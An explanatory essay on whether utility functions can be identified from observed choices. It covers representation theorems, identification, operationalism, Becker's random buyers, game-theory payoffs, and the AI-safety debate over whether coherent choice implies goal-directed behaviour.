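# Can utility functions be identified from observed choices, or do they only close a model?

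## What a utility function is and what identifying one would mean

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. Economists, philosophers and psychologists use utility functions to model choice by assuming that a person or firm picks the available option with the highest number. Nineteenth-century economists took the number to stand for an amount of satisfaction. In modern theory, the numbers only have to reproduce a pattern of preference. Nobody observes the numbers directly. A person's choices might determine them, or the modeller might put them in because the model gives no definite answer without them.

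The question now has practical importance in artificial intelligence. Researchers fit utility functions to the answers of large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and report the results as what the models value. If the answers do not determine a utility function, part of what the researchers report comes from their own assumptions.

### Preferences and the numbers that describe them

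The theory starts from a preference relation, which compares options two at a time. Someone weakly prefers A to B if they take A to be at least as good as B. They strictly prefer A to B if they weakly prefer A to B but not B to A, and they are indifferent if the weak preference runs both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions that the standard theory places on this relation:

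- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- **Transitivity:** if the person weakly prefers A to B and B to C, they weakly prefer A to C.

Both conditions can be disputed. Some people probably cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, for instance. Whether this counts against completeness depends on what a preference is. Many economists work with revealed preference, which they infer from what someone chose when something else was available. If preference is just choice, and the person has to choose something, completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed one.

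The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. Someone who swaps water for coffee, then coffee for tea, and then pays a little to swap the tea back for water ends up with the water they started with and less money. This is a reason why people's preferences ought to be transitive, but it doesn't show whether their actual choices are.

Now suppose that someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and tea over water, and that each pick reflects a strict preference. These preferences are complete and transitive over the three drinks, and there is a simple recipe for turning them into a utility function: give each drink the number of drinks on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. Tea gets 3, coffee 2 and water 1. The recipe works for any finite list of options, ties included, as long as the preferences are complete and transitive. A result of this kind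 is a representation theorem, a proof that some utility function describes any choices meeting certain conditions. (Afriat's theorem does a similar job for a record of purchases at different prices.)

The numbers 100, 2 and 1 describe the same picks equally well. So the picks don't support any statement that is true of one set of numbers and false of the other.

| Statement | With 3, 2, 1 | With 100, 2, 1 |
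|---|---|---|
| Tea ranks above coffee, and coffee above water | True | True |
| Tea leads coffee by as much as coffee leads water | True | False |
| Tea scores more than coffee and water together | False | True |
| The average of tea and water is higher than coffee | False | True |

A utility function is ordinal if only its ranking of the options has meaning. One can change the numbers in any way that keeps the ranking the same.

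The last row of the table matters when choices involve chance. Suppose a person can have either coffee or a coin toss between tea and water. A modeller could try to predict the choice by averaging the numbers for tea and water and comparing the result with the number for coffee, but the average is 2 on one set of numbers (a tie with coffee) and 50.5 on the other. Ordinal utility therefore gives no prediction here, and the modeller needs cardinal utility, which also fixes the relative size of the gaps between the numbers.

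Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring the gaps between utilities with lotteries. An experimenter offers a person a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with some probability and water otherwise, then adjusts the probability until the person is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of tea is 3/4. If water has a utility of 0 and tea 1, coffee has a utility of 3/4. If water has a utility of 1 and tea 5, coffee has a utility of 4, which is again three quarters of the way from water to tea. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed. On either scale, the gap between water and coffee is three times the gap between coffee and tea.

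The two original sets of numbers make different predictions if we read them as cardinal utilities. The person should be indifferent when the chance of tea is 1/2 if the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, and when it is 1/99 if they are 100, 2 and 1. Neither set fits someone who is indifferent when the chance is 3/4.

This assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences over lotteries take this form whenever they satisfy certain further conditions beyond completeness and transitivity. If a person breaks those conditions, perhaps because they dislike gambling as such, the figure of 3/4 reflects that dislike as well as their taste for coffee.

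Even cardinal utility has no natural zero, so "tea is worth twice as much as coffee" has no fixed meaning. It also doesn't allow comparisons between people. Two people could share the same ranking and the same indifference point of 3/4 while one loves tea and the other finds it the least bad of three poor drinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could differ in this way even if they agreed about every lottery.

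### Identification

Econometricians have a standard way of asking whether data determine a quantity. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces it to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows exactly the probability distribution that generates the observations, which no finite sample could reveal. Any doubt that remains about the quantity then cannot be due to a small sample.

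Estimation and identification are separate problems. Estimation approximates a quantity from a limited sample, and it becomes more precise as observations are added. A quantity is identified if unlimited ideal data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. If they leave several, collecting more of the same data does not help. Manski's two remedies are stronger assumptions and data of a different kind.

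A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they prefer tea to coffee. Of these, 800 reply, and 60% of the replies favour tea. If none of the 200 people who didn't reply prefers tea, the share among all 1,000 is 48%. If all of them do, it is 68%. Asking a million people would not narrow this range if a fifth of them still declined to answer.

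The researcher can get a single figure of 60%, instead of a twenty-point range, by assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did. But nothing in the data supports this assumption. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. His more general "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. He recommends that researchers first report the range that follows from weak assumptions, and then show how much each stronger assumption narrows it.

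Likewise, watching the person choose between tea, coffee and water a thousand times would make an observer more confident of the order but reveal nothing about the gaps. Choices between lotteries do provide information about the gaps, if we assume the person maximizes expected utility. With water still at 0 and tea at 1, taking coffee over an even chance of tea or water puts coffee at 1/2 or above. Turning down coffee for a nine-in-ten chance of tea, and otherwise water, puts it at 9/10 or below. These two answers partially identify coffee's position, and well-chosen further questions would narrow the interval. Without the expected-utility assumption, the same answers would not restrict coffee's position on the scale.

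So "do choices identify utility?" is not yet a complete question. It needs a list of the choices on record and of the assumptions in force, and it needs to say which feature of the function is at stake, since the order may be identified where the gaps are not. (The free choice of zero and unit does not count as a failure. To identify a cardinal utility function is to identify it up to that choice.)

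### Operational criteria

A quantity can be identified only if it means something. One way to check is to ask for an operational criterion, a procedure someone could carry out to test whether a concept applies.

The demand goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked on extreme pressures. His experiments reached pressures at which existing gauges failed, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant where no instrument could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he concluded that a "concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example was length, which a surveyor can measure by laying a ruler along a wall and an astronomer by timing a beam of light to the moon and back. Bridgman held that these different operations strictly define different concepts. He allowed scientists to use one name for both, provided the two procedures give the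 same numbers wherever both can be used.

As a theory of meaning, this is too strict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard it as extreme and outmoded. *From Pareto to Bridgman* (Timponelli, 2021) credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with one objection, which concerns words for dispositions. An object can be soluble even if it burns up before anyone puts it in water. "Preference" seems to be such a word, since someone may prefer tea to coffee without ever having faced the choice.

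Bridgman's practical advice holds despite the objection. Researchers can ask people to rate drinks, record what they buy, or offer them lotteries. All three procedures produce numbers called utility, but researchers need to check whether the numbers agree where the procedures overlap.

Economists had their own reasons to take Bridgman seriously. By 1892 Irving Fisher was arguing that they could work from the choices of buyers and sellers without settling what pleasure is. Vilfredo Pareto took a similar view around 1900, but thought measurable utility could be kept as a hypothesis, as physicists then kept the ether in optics without being sure it existed. Paul Samuelson thought these reforms were incomplete. In 1938, Timponelli recounts, he asked whether utility analysis had become "meaningless in the operational sense of modern science". According to *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist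 thesis* (Cohen, 1995), he proposed redefining utility operationally as revealed preference.

Samuelson's best-known phrase, "operationally meaningful theorems", nevertheless sets a different test from Bridgman's, which required a procedure behind each concept. Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, explains that Samuelson meant statements about the world that data could in principle refute. Backhouse thinks this is closer to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted scientific claims to be tested by observation, than to Bridgman.

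The claim that some fixed ranking lies behind the person's picks among the three drinks passes Samuelson's test, because a strict preference for water over tea, alongside the other two picks, would refute it. The claim that tea's utility exceeds coffee's by 98 units fails the test, because no choice among drinks received for certain could count against the figure of 98. A theory of utility maximisation can therefore be refutable even though the numbers in it are arbitrary. Choices that fit the theory are evidence that some utility function describes them, but they may be no evidence about which one.

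### Two answers and the ground between them

One view is that the numbers in a utility function can be recovered from choices. A defender of this view has to show that, under independently supported assumptions, only one function fits the recorded choices, apart from its zero and unit. The opposing view is that the modeller supplies the function. Many functions fit the choices, and the modeller picks one because the model needs one to give definite answers. Utility is then a closure device, an assumption added to complete the model without independent evidence that it is true.

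Another possibility is that choices fix some features of the function and assumptions fix the rest. In the drinks example, the order seems to come from the picks, and the gaps from lotteries combined with the expected-utility assumption. But the order also depends on the assumption that each pick reflected a strict preference. If a pick shows only that the chosen drink was no worse than the other, then the numbers 1, 1 and 1 fit all three picks as well as 3, 2 and 1 do.

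## Utility as an assumption that makes a model give definite answers

Suppose a buyer has 100 to spend on two goods that cost 2 and 5 a unit. If the buyer spends everything, the quantities x and y must satisfy 2x + 5y = 100. This is one equation with two unknowns, so it allows many purchases, including 50 units of only the first good, 20 units of only the second, and any mixture on the line between them. To predict a particular purchase, an economist needs a second equation.

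A utility function can supply the second equation that a model needs, alongside the budget, to give a definite answer. Suppose a buyer chooses quantities x and y of two goods, with the budget 2x + 5y = 100, to maximise x^0.4 y^0.6, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas. At the best affordable purchase, a little more money would add the same amount of utility whichever good it was spent on, which here means y = 0.6x. Substituting this into the budget gives 5x = 100, so x = 20 and y = 12.

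Other second equations would have given the same answer. A buyer who spends 40% of any income on the first good and 60% on the second, purely from habit, also buys 20 and 12. So does a buyer who always takes three units of the second good with every five of the first. (One could write down a utility function for this buyer too, but the prediction doesn't need it.) Someone who saw only this single purchase couldn't tell which of the three buyers had made it.

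A change in price can distinguish some of these buyers. If the price of the first good doubles to 4, the buyer with fixed proportions takes about 14.3 units of it, while the Cobb–Douglas maximiser and the buyer with the spending habit both take 10. Maximising x^0.4 y^0.6 always means spending 40% of income on the first good, so these last two buy the same amounts at every price and income, and no record of purchases would show whether a buyer has the utility function or the habit.

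### Becker's random buyers

In his 1962 paper "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory", Gary Becker asked how much of the theory of demand would survive if households maximised nothing. One of his imaginary households picks a point on its budget line at random, with every point equally likely. It buys between 0 and 50 units of the first good, and 25 on average. When the price doubles from 2 to 4, the maximum falls to 25 and the average to 12.5. A large group of these households therefore buys less when the price rises, as maximisers normally do in textbook theory.

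Becker also considered households that, out of inertia, try to keep buying what they bought before. A household used to buying 20 units of one good and 12 of another would need 140 to do so at the new price. It has only 100, so it has to buy less of at least one good, whether or not it has preferences.

Random choice can match ordinary theory in the average amounts bought as well as in the direction of change. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, lets each buyer divide their income at random, under any probability distribution that does not change with prices or income. The average purchase is then exactly what some Cobb–Douglas maximiser would buy. If random spending on the first good averages 40% of income, the matching utility function is the x^0.4 y^0.6 of the original example. For Becker's households, it is x^0.5 y^0.5.

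| Buyers | Units of the first good at price 2 | At price 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise x^0.4 y^0.6 | 20 | 10 |
| Spend 40% on it from habit | 20 | 10 |
| Spend a random share that averages 40% | 20 on average | 10 on average |
| Pick any point on the budget line with equal chance | 25 on average | 12.5 on average |

Individual random buyers are easier to recognise. In one of Peck's simulations, 8 of 14 bought more of the good at a higher price at least once. Utility maximisation allows this, but a buyer's response to a change in both price and income can contradict it. Suppose a buyer with an income of 100 takes 20 units of one good at a price of 2 and 12 of another at a price of 5. The price of the first good then doubles, and the buyer's income rises to 140, which is just enough to buy the same again. If the buyer now takes 25 and 8, the two choices conflict, because 25 and 8 would have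 cost only 90 at the old prices and the buyer could still have bought 20 and 12 at the new ones. Any purchase of more than 20 units of the first good creates the same conflict. The new budget allows between 0 and 35 units, so a random buyer takes more than 20 three times in seven.

Averaging over enough buyers removes these conflicts. In Peck's simulation, an average over ten buyers still contained a conflict, but an average over fifty did not. Market data can therefore fit a utility function that no buyer in the market has. Becker's summary, quoted in Fresh Economic Thinking, was that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational".

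This weakens a good deal of apparent evidence for maximisation. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes a review by the economist Bruce Caldwell of five empirical tests of the rationality hypothesis, all of which he thought too ambiguous to confirm it. One test was intended to show that rats have downward-sloping demand curves. If Becker is right, rats that choose at random within a budget will usually have them too.

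Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, extended the idea from buyers to whole markets. They replaced the human traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy for more than its assigned value or sell for less than its assigned cost. Allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved, came close to 100%. The restriction rules out every trade that would make a loss, and the price of a trade doesn't change the total gain. If a buyer with a value of 10 trades with a seller whose cost is 6, they gain 4 between them at any price. Efficiency is lost only if the wrong traders pair up or worthwhile trades never happen.

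The restriction does build a little rationality into the market, since people who trade at random might well make losses. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which the result also depended crucially on a detail of the trading rules that earlier work had missed.

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, replied that Becker had not got rid of rationality. As Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Becker's buyers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set them, presumably firms that notice changes and respond sensibly. Becker's argument also needs a constraint that physically removes options. A writer on Econlib gives the example of a pedestrian who can hand over his wallet or keep walking. If he picks between the two at random, a mugger's presence makes no difference.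 A mugger changes what people do only if they recognise the danger and care about it.

### Friedman's defence

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of maximisation nine years before Becker's paper. His example was an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he has not. Friedman argued that economists may likewise assume that people maximise utility, however unrealistic this is, provided the predictions are correct. On this view, economists have no reason to reject a utility function just because the modeller assumed it.

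Becker meant to support this way of doing economics, but his result can also be used to argue against it. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that if prediction is the only standard, economists ought to widen the assumption to cover non-rational behaviour, because the wider assumption predicts the same demand curves and is less restrictive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), parodies the case for keeping the rationality assumption as "This assumption is superfluous, therefore it should be retained". He suggests that one might as well assume that people maximise utility and that utility is purple.

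Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, imagine a black box that perfectly predicts a person's choice from any set of options. They doubt it would be of much use to someone designing an auction, who would have to try every possible design because the box doesn't show why the person chooses as they do. A simple account in terms of beliefs and aims may be less accurate but more useful, because people can use it to reason about new cases. This seems a good reason to work with utility functions, but it isn't evidence that buyers have them.

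The difference matters most when economists move from what people buy to whether they are better off. The random household that ends up with 25 units does not prefer them to 20. Sundstrom (2014) accepts Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational" if it means only that demand curves slope down, but warns against reading it as a claim about efficiency. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer go further, saying that economists who relax the assumption of rationality must also give up the claim that markets are optimal. Gode and Sunder could measure efficiency only because they had assigned the values themselves. A utility function can therefore be unnecessary for predicting demand but essential for judging welfare, and evidence that it predicts demand does not support conclusions about welfare.

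The as-if defence has also affected how economists run experiments. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examine experiments that compare utility maximisation with Becker's random choice. A later version, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, surveys six of them and concludes that the as-if defence is weak in several senses and has harmed how the experiments were designed. Uniform random choice is in any case rather easy to outperform, and outperforming it does not show that utility maximisation also outperforms the spending habit.

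### Other meanings of closure

The complaint that utility only completes a model draws on arguments by different authors about different problems. In some of these arguments, "closure" has meanings that don't fit the two-good example.

Amartya Sen's 1963 article on theories of income distribution is the closest parallel in form, except that his model has too many equations. It describes an economy with one good, a given stock of capital and full employment. Output depends on capital and labour. The wage equals what an extra worker adds to output. Wages and profits together make up output, investment equals saving, and investment also equals what firms independently plan to invest. These five equations have only four unknowns (output, the wage, profits and investment) and in general no solution, so one assumption must be dropped. Neoclassical economists drop the independent investment plans,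 neo-Keynesians such as Nicholas Kaldor drop the wage equation, and one can also follow Keynes and drop full employment. Economists later called such a choice a closure rule. The choice is substantive because it changes what determines wages in the model.

In lectures in the 1960s, Karl Popper advised social scientists to explain behaviour by describing a person's situation, including their aims and knowledge, and then assuming that people act appropriately to their situation as they see it. He compared this rationality principle to Newton's laws of motion, which turn a static model of the solar system into one whose planets move. Unlike most defenders of rationality, Popper said that his principle was false, giving the example of a flustered driver who keeps trying to park where there are no spaces. But he thought that when an explanation fails, researchers learn more by revising their description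 of the situation than by giving up the principle. Economists often treat utility maximisation in the same way, changing the tastes they attribute to people while still assuming that people maximise utility. Someone who does this should not count the survival of the assumption as evidence for it.

Spiro Latsis, in "Situational Determinism in Economics" (1972), examined cases where the situation alone determines what someone does. A firm in a perfectly competitive market can't affect the price, and it goes out of business unless it produces the most profitable quantity. Latsis called this a single-exit situation. Economists can leave out the owner's wishes and habits of thought because they don't change the prediction. In a market with a handful of large firms, each watching the others, the situation may be multiple-exit, meaning that several courses of action are viable and the situation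 doesn't determine which one a firm takes. Becker's budget line falls between the two, since it restricts the average purchase without determining any individual one. If Latsis is right, claims about what someone wants matter most in multiple-exit cases, where predictions from the situation alone give those claims the least support.

The Cambridge economist Tony Lawson uses "closure" in yet another sense. For critical realists like him, according to Fleetwood's *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, a closed system is a part of the world with regularities of the form "whenever x happens, y happens", including statistical regularities. Lawson (2010), in *Really Reorienting Modern Economics*, gives two conditions that together guarantee such regularities. The mechanism must be constant (the intrinsic condition), and nothing else can interfere with it (the extrinsic condition).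 Natural scientists usually need a laboratory to create a closed system, and Lawson complains that economists just assume they have one.

Rationality axioms meet the intrinsic condition by fixing how a person responds to given circumstances. Lawson adds in the World Economics Association's *Interview with Tony Lawson* that "any old specification will do" for this purpose, including a mechanical rule. He objects to mathematical models of society in general, not just to utility functions, so he would object equally to the spending habit and to Becker's random households, whose average purchases fall regularly when the price rises.

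This looks too strong as a general objection. Hodgson (2006), in *On the Problem of Formalism in Economics*, points out that if formal models needed strictly closed systems, biologists, physicists and engineers could not use them either. Lawson accepts that economists can forecast electricity demand in very cold regions, where temperature dominates everything else. Hodgson replies that demand there also depends on the price of electricity, which depends on world markets. If an approximately closed system is good enough for electricity, Lawson needs to say how close the approximation has to be. Mohun and Veneziani (2010), in *Reorienting Economics?*, likewise treat closure as a matter of degree and note that no sensible person abandons a theory over one outlying observation.

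Hodgson adds that a model with false closing assumptions can still establish something. In Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of housing, residents have only a slight preference for neighbours of their own ethnic group, yet they end up in segregated districts. Real cities also contain bigots, but Schelling left them out to show that segregation can arise without them.

Lawson (2019) still maintains, in *Mathematical modelling in economics*, that treating an open system as closed distorts it and doesn't merely simplify it. Whether or not he is right, closing assumptions are common throughout science, so a critic of utility functions needs an objection beyond the fact that they close a model.

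### Payoffs in games

The problem is acute in game theory because theorists usually assign utilities before observing any choices. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the theory predicts that both will defect. But in experiments with payoffs like these in dollars, many people cooperate.

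One can take this as a refutation of the theory, or say that the players cared about something besides their own dollars. In the second case, the dollar payoffs were not their utilities, and they were not playing a prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore, define payoffs so that a player always chooses the option with the higher payoff. This definition makes cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma impossible, so no experiment could find a case of it.

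Jörgen Weibull, in "Testing Game Theory" (2004), argued that many supposed refutations of game theory test the theory together with the assumption that players care only about their own money. He proposed that experimenters find out how the players rank the possible outcomes before testing whether they play as the theory predicts. This is good advice, but it can be difficult to follow. Someone might accept $2 out of $10 if the other player had no alternative, and refuse the same $2 from a player who could have offered half. If preferences depend on the game in this way, asking about the outcomes apart from the game won't reveal them.

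Another approach is to fit a richer utility function. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that a player's utility is their own money, minus α times the amount by which they are behind the other player, minus β times the amount by which they are ahead. α represents something like envy, and β something like guilt. In the game above, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β and cooperating is worth 3, so a player who is sure the other will cooperate will also cooperate if β is at least 0.4. The same player will defect if they are sure the other will defect.

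Even with two free parameters, the theory rules out some behaviour if each person's parameters have to stay the same across games. Suppose the player also has $10 to divide with a stranger who has no say. The formula implies keeping everything if β is below 0.5 and giving away half if it is above. So someone who gives half has a β of at least 0.5, and must then cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate. No value of β fits a person who shares the $10 equally but defects against such a partner. The theory also doesn't easily explain why people give away $2 or $3, which is fairly common. A modeller could allow for this by making guilt increase more than proportionally with the gap, but the theory would then exclude less.

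In an angry exchange in 2010, Binmore and Avner Shaked accused Fehr and Schmidt of failing to keep to this discipline. They said that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the distribution of α and β to suit the data and changed it from one paper to another, so that their apparent predictions were really fits. Fehr and Schmidt replied that their applications were consistent with one another and that their critics had misdescribed the theory. The two sides seem to have disagreed much more about whether Fehr and Schmidt had met the standard than about the standard itself. If researchers choose new parameters for each game, the utility function only describes what happened in that game. It passes a test it could have failed when parameters taken from one set of games correctly predict behaviour in another.

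### Whether the assumption forbids anything

Dekel and Lipman use insurance to make a similar point. One could say that a man insures his house because he just likes buying insurance policies. This fits the observation perfectly but implies almost nothing about the rest of his behaviour. If he insures it because he dislikes risk, he should also tend to insure his car and boat and to avoid risky investments. The second explanation is worth more because these predictions could turn out to be false.

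The same test applies to any closing assumption. If the assumption forbids some behaviour that people could actually show, it does little harm, because observers can find out that it is wrong. If it forbids nothing, it is empty. The assumption that the buyer maximises x^0.4 y^0.6 forbids spending half of one's income on the first good. The much weaker assumption that the buyer maximises some fixed function of the two quantities, and always prefers more to less, still forbids buying 20 and 12 and later switching to 25 and 8 in the way described above. But if the function may change between the two purchases, even that switch is allowed, and so is everything else within the budget. (A modeller who may also redefine the outcomes after the fact can find a function that any behaviour whatever maximises.)

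An assumption can pass the test without being true. The spending habit rules out exactly the same purchases as the Cobb–Douglas function, so any purchases that fit one also fit the other. A modeller also doesn't always have to start again after a single failure. Dekel and Lipman's man might play poker with his friends now and then, which someone who cared only about money and always disliked risk would not do. Dekel and Lipman would keep the model for predicting what insurance he buys and explain the poker by his enjoyment of the game. That is reasonable for one exception, particularly if he also turns down bets with strangers. But a modeller who added a new pleasure for every exception would be back to explaining the man's insurance by saying that he just likes buying it.

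## What counts as a decision

An observer in a café sees a customer's arm move and a cup leave the counter, and writes "chose tea over coffee" in a notebook. To write that entry, he had to assume that the movement was a decision rather than a reflex, that the customer could have had coffee, and that "tea" is the right description of what she chose. Any of these could be wrong. The coffee might have run out, or she might have wanted whatever her friend was having. Anyone who fits a utility function to the notebook makes the same three assumptions, and the movements alone don't show whether any of them is true.

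### A utility function for a falling stone

If the observer may settle these matters however he likes, everything maximises utility. The proof is short. Call everything that has happened to a system so far its history h, and define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system does after h, and 0 otherwise.

After any history, the utility function assigns 1 to what the system does and 0 to every alternative, so the system always takes the option with the highest utility. It can't gain by giving up a point now for more later, because no step scores more than 1. The exception is a machine that switches itself off at its third step, which scores 3 and could score more by staying on. Assigning 0 to every step after the first departure from the system's actual behavior fixes this, because staying on then scores only 2. If the system behaves randomly, the function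 assigns 1 to every action that has some chance of occurring.

A stone dropped from 20 metres falls about 5 metres in the first second and 15 in the next. If we treat the stone's next position as its action, and assign utility 1 to falling on this schedule and 0 to any other motion, the stone maximises utility. A function that assigns 0 to everything also works, since no action is then better than any other. Neither function helps predict how a stone will move. To write the first one for a stone on the moon, we would already need to know how stones fall there.

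Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, uses this construction against an argument in AI safety. The argument is that a trader could exploit an AI system that chose inconsistently, as in the money pump, so highly capable systems will choose consistently, and will therefore maximise expected utility and pursue goals. Shah objects to the final step. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces the objection to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He considers the objection sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also accepts that some utility function fits even a creature that only twitches, but argues that coherence still pushes systems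 towards goals.

The natural reply to the stone is to restrict what utility may depend on. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examines this reply using a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility may depend on the whole journey, there is nothing inconsistent here, because the traveller may simply like going in circles. Now suppose utility depends only on money and on which city the traveller is in. Let F, J and B be the values of being in the three cities and m the value of $50, and suppose the traveller could have stayed put each time. The three trips then require

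J − m > F, B − m > J, and F − m > B.

Adding these gives −3m > 0, which is impossible if money is worth anything. So the restricted theory does forbid something.

Ngo doubts that anyone can justify the restriction in general. It excludes some perfectly sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, since no snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state. They are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. If those differences count, the F in the last inequality is not the F in the first, and the contradiction disappears. To keep it, the observer has to decide that sunburn doesn't matter. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour and that it would be better to talk about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. (He later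 added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he stood by the broad argument.)

A system's history sometimes supports a restriction. If developers reward an AI system only for where it ends up, spending resources to go in circles lowers its reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on facts about the training, not on a theorem about coherent choice.

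A restriction on utility doesn't by itself exclude the stone, either. If utility depends only on height, and lower is better, the falling stone still maximizes it. The fall isn't a decision because the stone had no alternative.

### Which options were available

Schwarz argues in *Objects of Choice* (2020) that even someone who knew a person's beliefs and utilities exactly could not predict what the person would do without also knowing their options. In his example, a person falling out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever they think, whereas which way a hiker turns at a junction depends on what the hiker believes and wants. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible change in the person's beliefs and desires would lead to it. A person can do something, in the relevant sense, if some available decision would bring it about. A stone has no beliefs or desires to vary, so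 on this account it has no options.

On Schwarz's account, a person's options depend on what they would do if their desires were different. This is a problem for anyone hoping to infer desires from choices, because the observer needs to know the options first. The problem is manageable in a café, where an observer who saw other customers buy coffee at the same counter a minute ago can infer that coffee was available. That inference relies on the customers being alike in the relevant ways, so it is much less safe with an unfamiliar kind of system.

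The observer must also describe each option as the chooser understands it. In Schwarz's example, someone finds a blueberry shrub but can't rule out that its berries are poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose the person puts the chance of poison at 10%, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 5, eating a tutsan berry −100 and walking away 0. Eating a berry then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so the person walks away. A botanist watching this might record "turned down a blueberry" and wrongly conclude that the person dislikes blueberries, because that description includes a fact the person didn't know.

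Schwarz proposes that a good list of options should meet three further conditions:

- **Ability:** the person can bring about every option on the list.
- **Cover:** if the person can bring something about, choosing some option on the list would bring it about.
- **Maximality:** the list has no option that a more specific option entails. Someone who can raise their left hand or their right does not have "raise a hand" as a third option.

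It can be hard to meet these requirements while leaving out everything the person is unsure of. Suppose someone believes her options are A and B when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. If the list includes B, the theory recommends something she can't do, and if it includes C, the theory recommends something she doesn't know she can do. Schwarz proposes giving the model of the person a special set of "virtual" options, each of which corresponds to a decision without describing it. If he is right, options are part of a theory about the chooser, and a list of what is on the café's counter only roughly approximates them.

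### The last apple

Outcomes raise a similar problem. In "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket containing one apple. She wants it but politely takes nothing. If the basket had contained two apples, she would have taken one. If these choices reflect strict preferences, no utility function over "apple" and "nothing" fits both, because the first requires "nothing" to rank above "apple" and the second requires the reverse. Her choices also violate a condition economists often impose, that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice.

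We can easily make her choices consistent by assigning a utility of 2 to taking an apple and leaving another, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple. Both choices then maximise utility, and the description seems fair because taking the last apple is ruder.

But if the observer can always include the menu in the outcome, he can find a utility function that fits anyone's choices. Suppose a person picks one fruit from each menu of two or three fruits that can be made from an apple, a banana and a pear. There are three menus of two fruits and one of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible sets of picks. Only six of them match a strict ranking of the fruits. If "an apple when there was a pear" and "an apple when there was a banana" are different outcomes, each of the 24 fits some utility function. The stone example works the same way, with histories instead of menus.

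John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), asked when such redescription is legitimate. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, since staying at home would be cowardly. Maurice can avoid this cycle by saying that staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, though the day of the week on which the offer came probably isn't.

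This keeps the consistency requirement from becoming trivial, but the observer now needs a view about which preferences are rational before he can decide whether a record of choices is consistent. Distinguishing outcomes whenever the person cares about the difference would instead require him to know already what he is trying to find out. Broome also noticed that redescribing outcomes creates preferences that no choice could reveal. For example, nobody can offer Maurice a direct choice between staying at home having refused only Rome and staying at home having refused only the mountains.

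Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein suggested a more practical approach in "(A, f): Choice with Frames" (2008). They record each choice with both the menu A and a frame f, an observable feature of the situation that shouldn't affect a rational assessment of the options, such as their order on a list. For example, a diner might order the first acceptable wine on the list. If two wines are acceptable and the record leaves out their order, the diner's preference seems to keep reversing. Recording the order shows that the diner chooses whichever of the two comes first. Taken together, the choices across all orders match those of someone indifferent between the two wines, although the diner may never have compared them.

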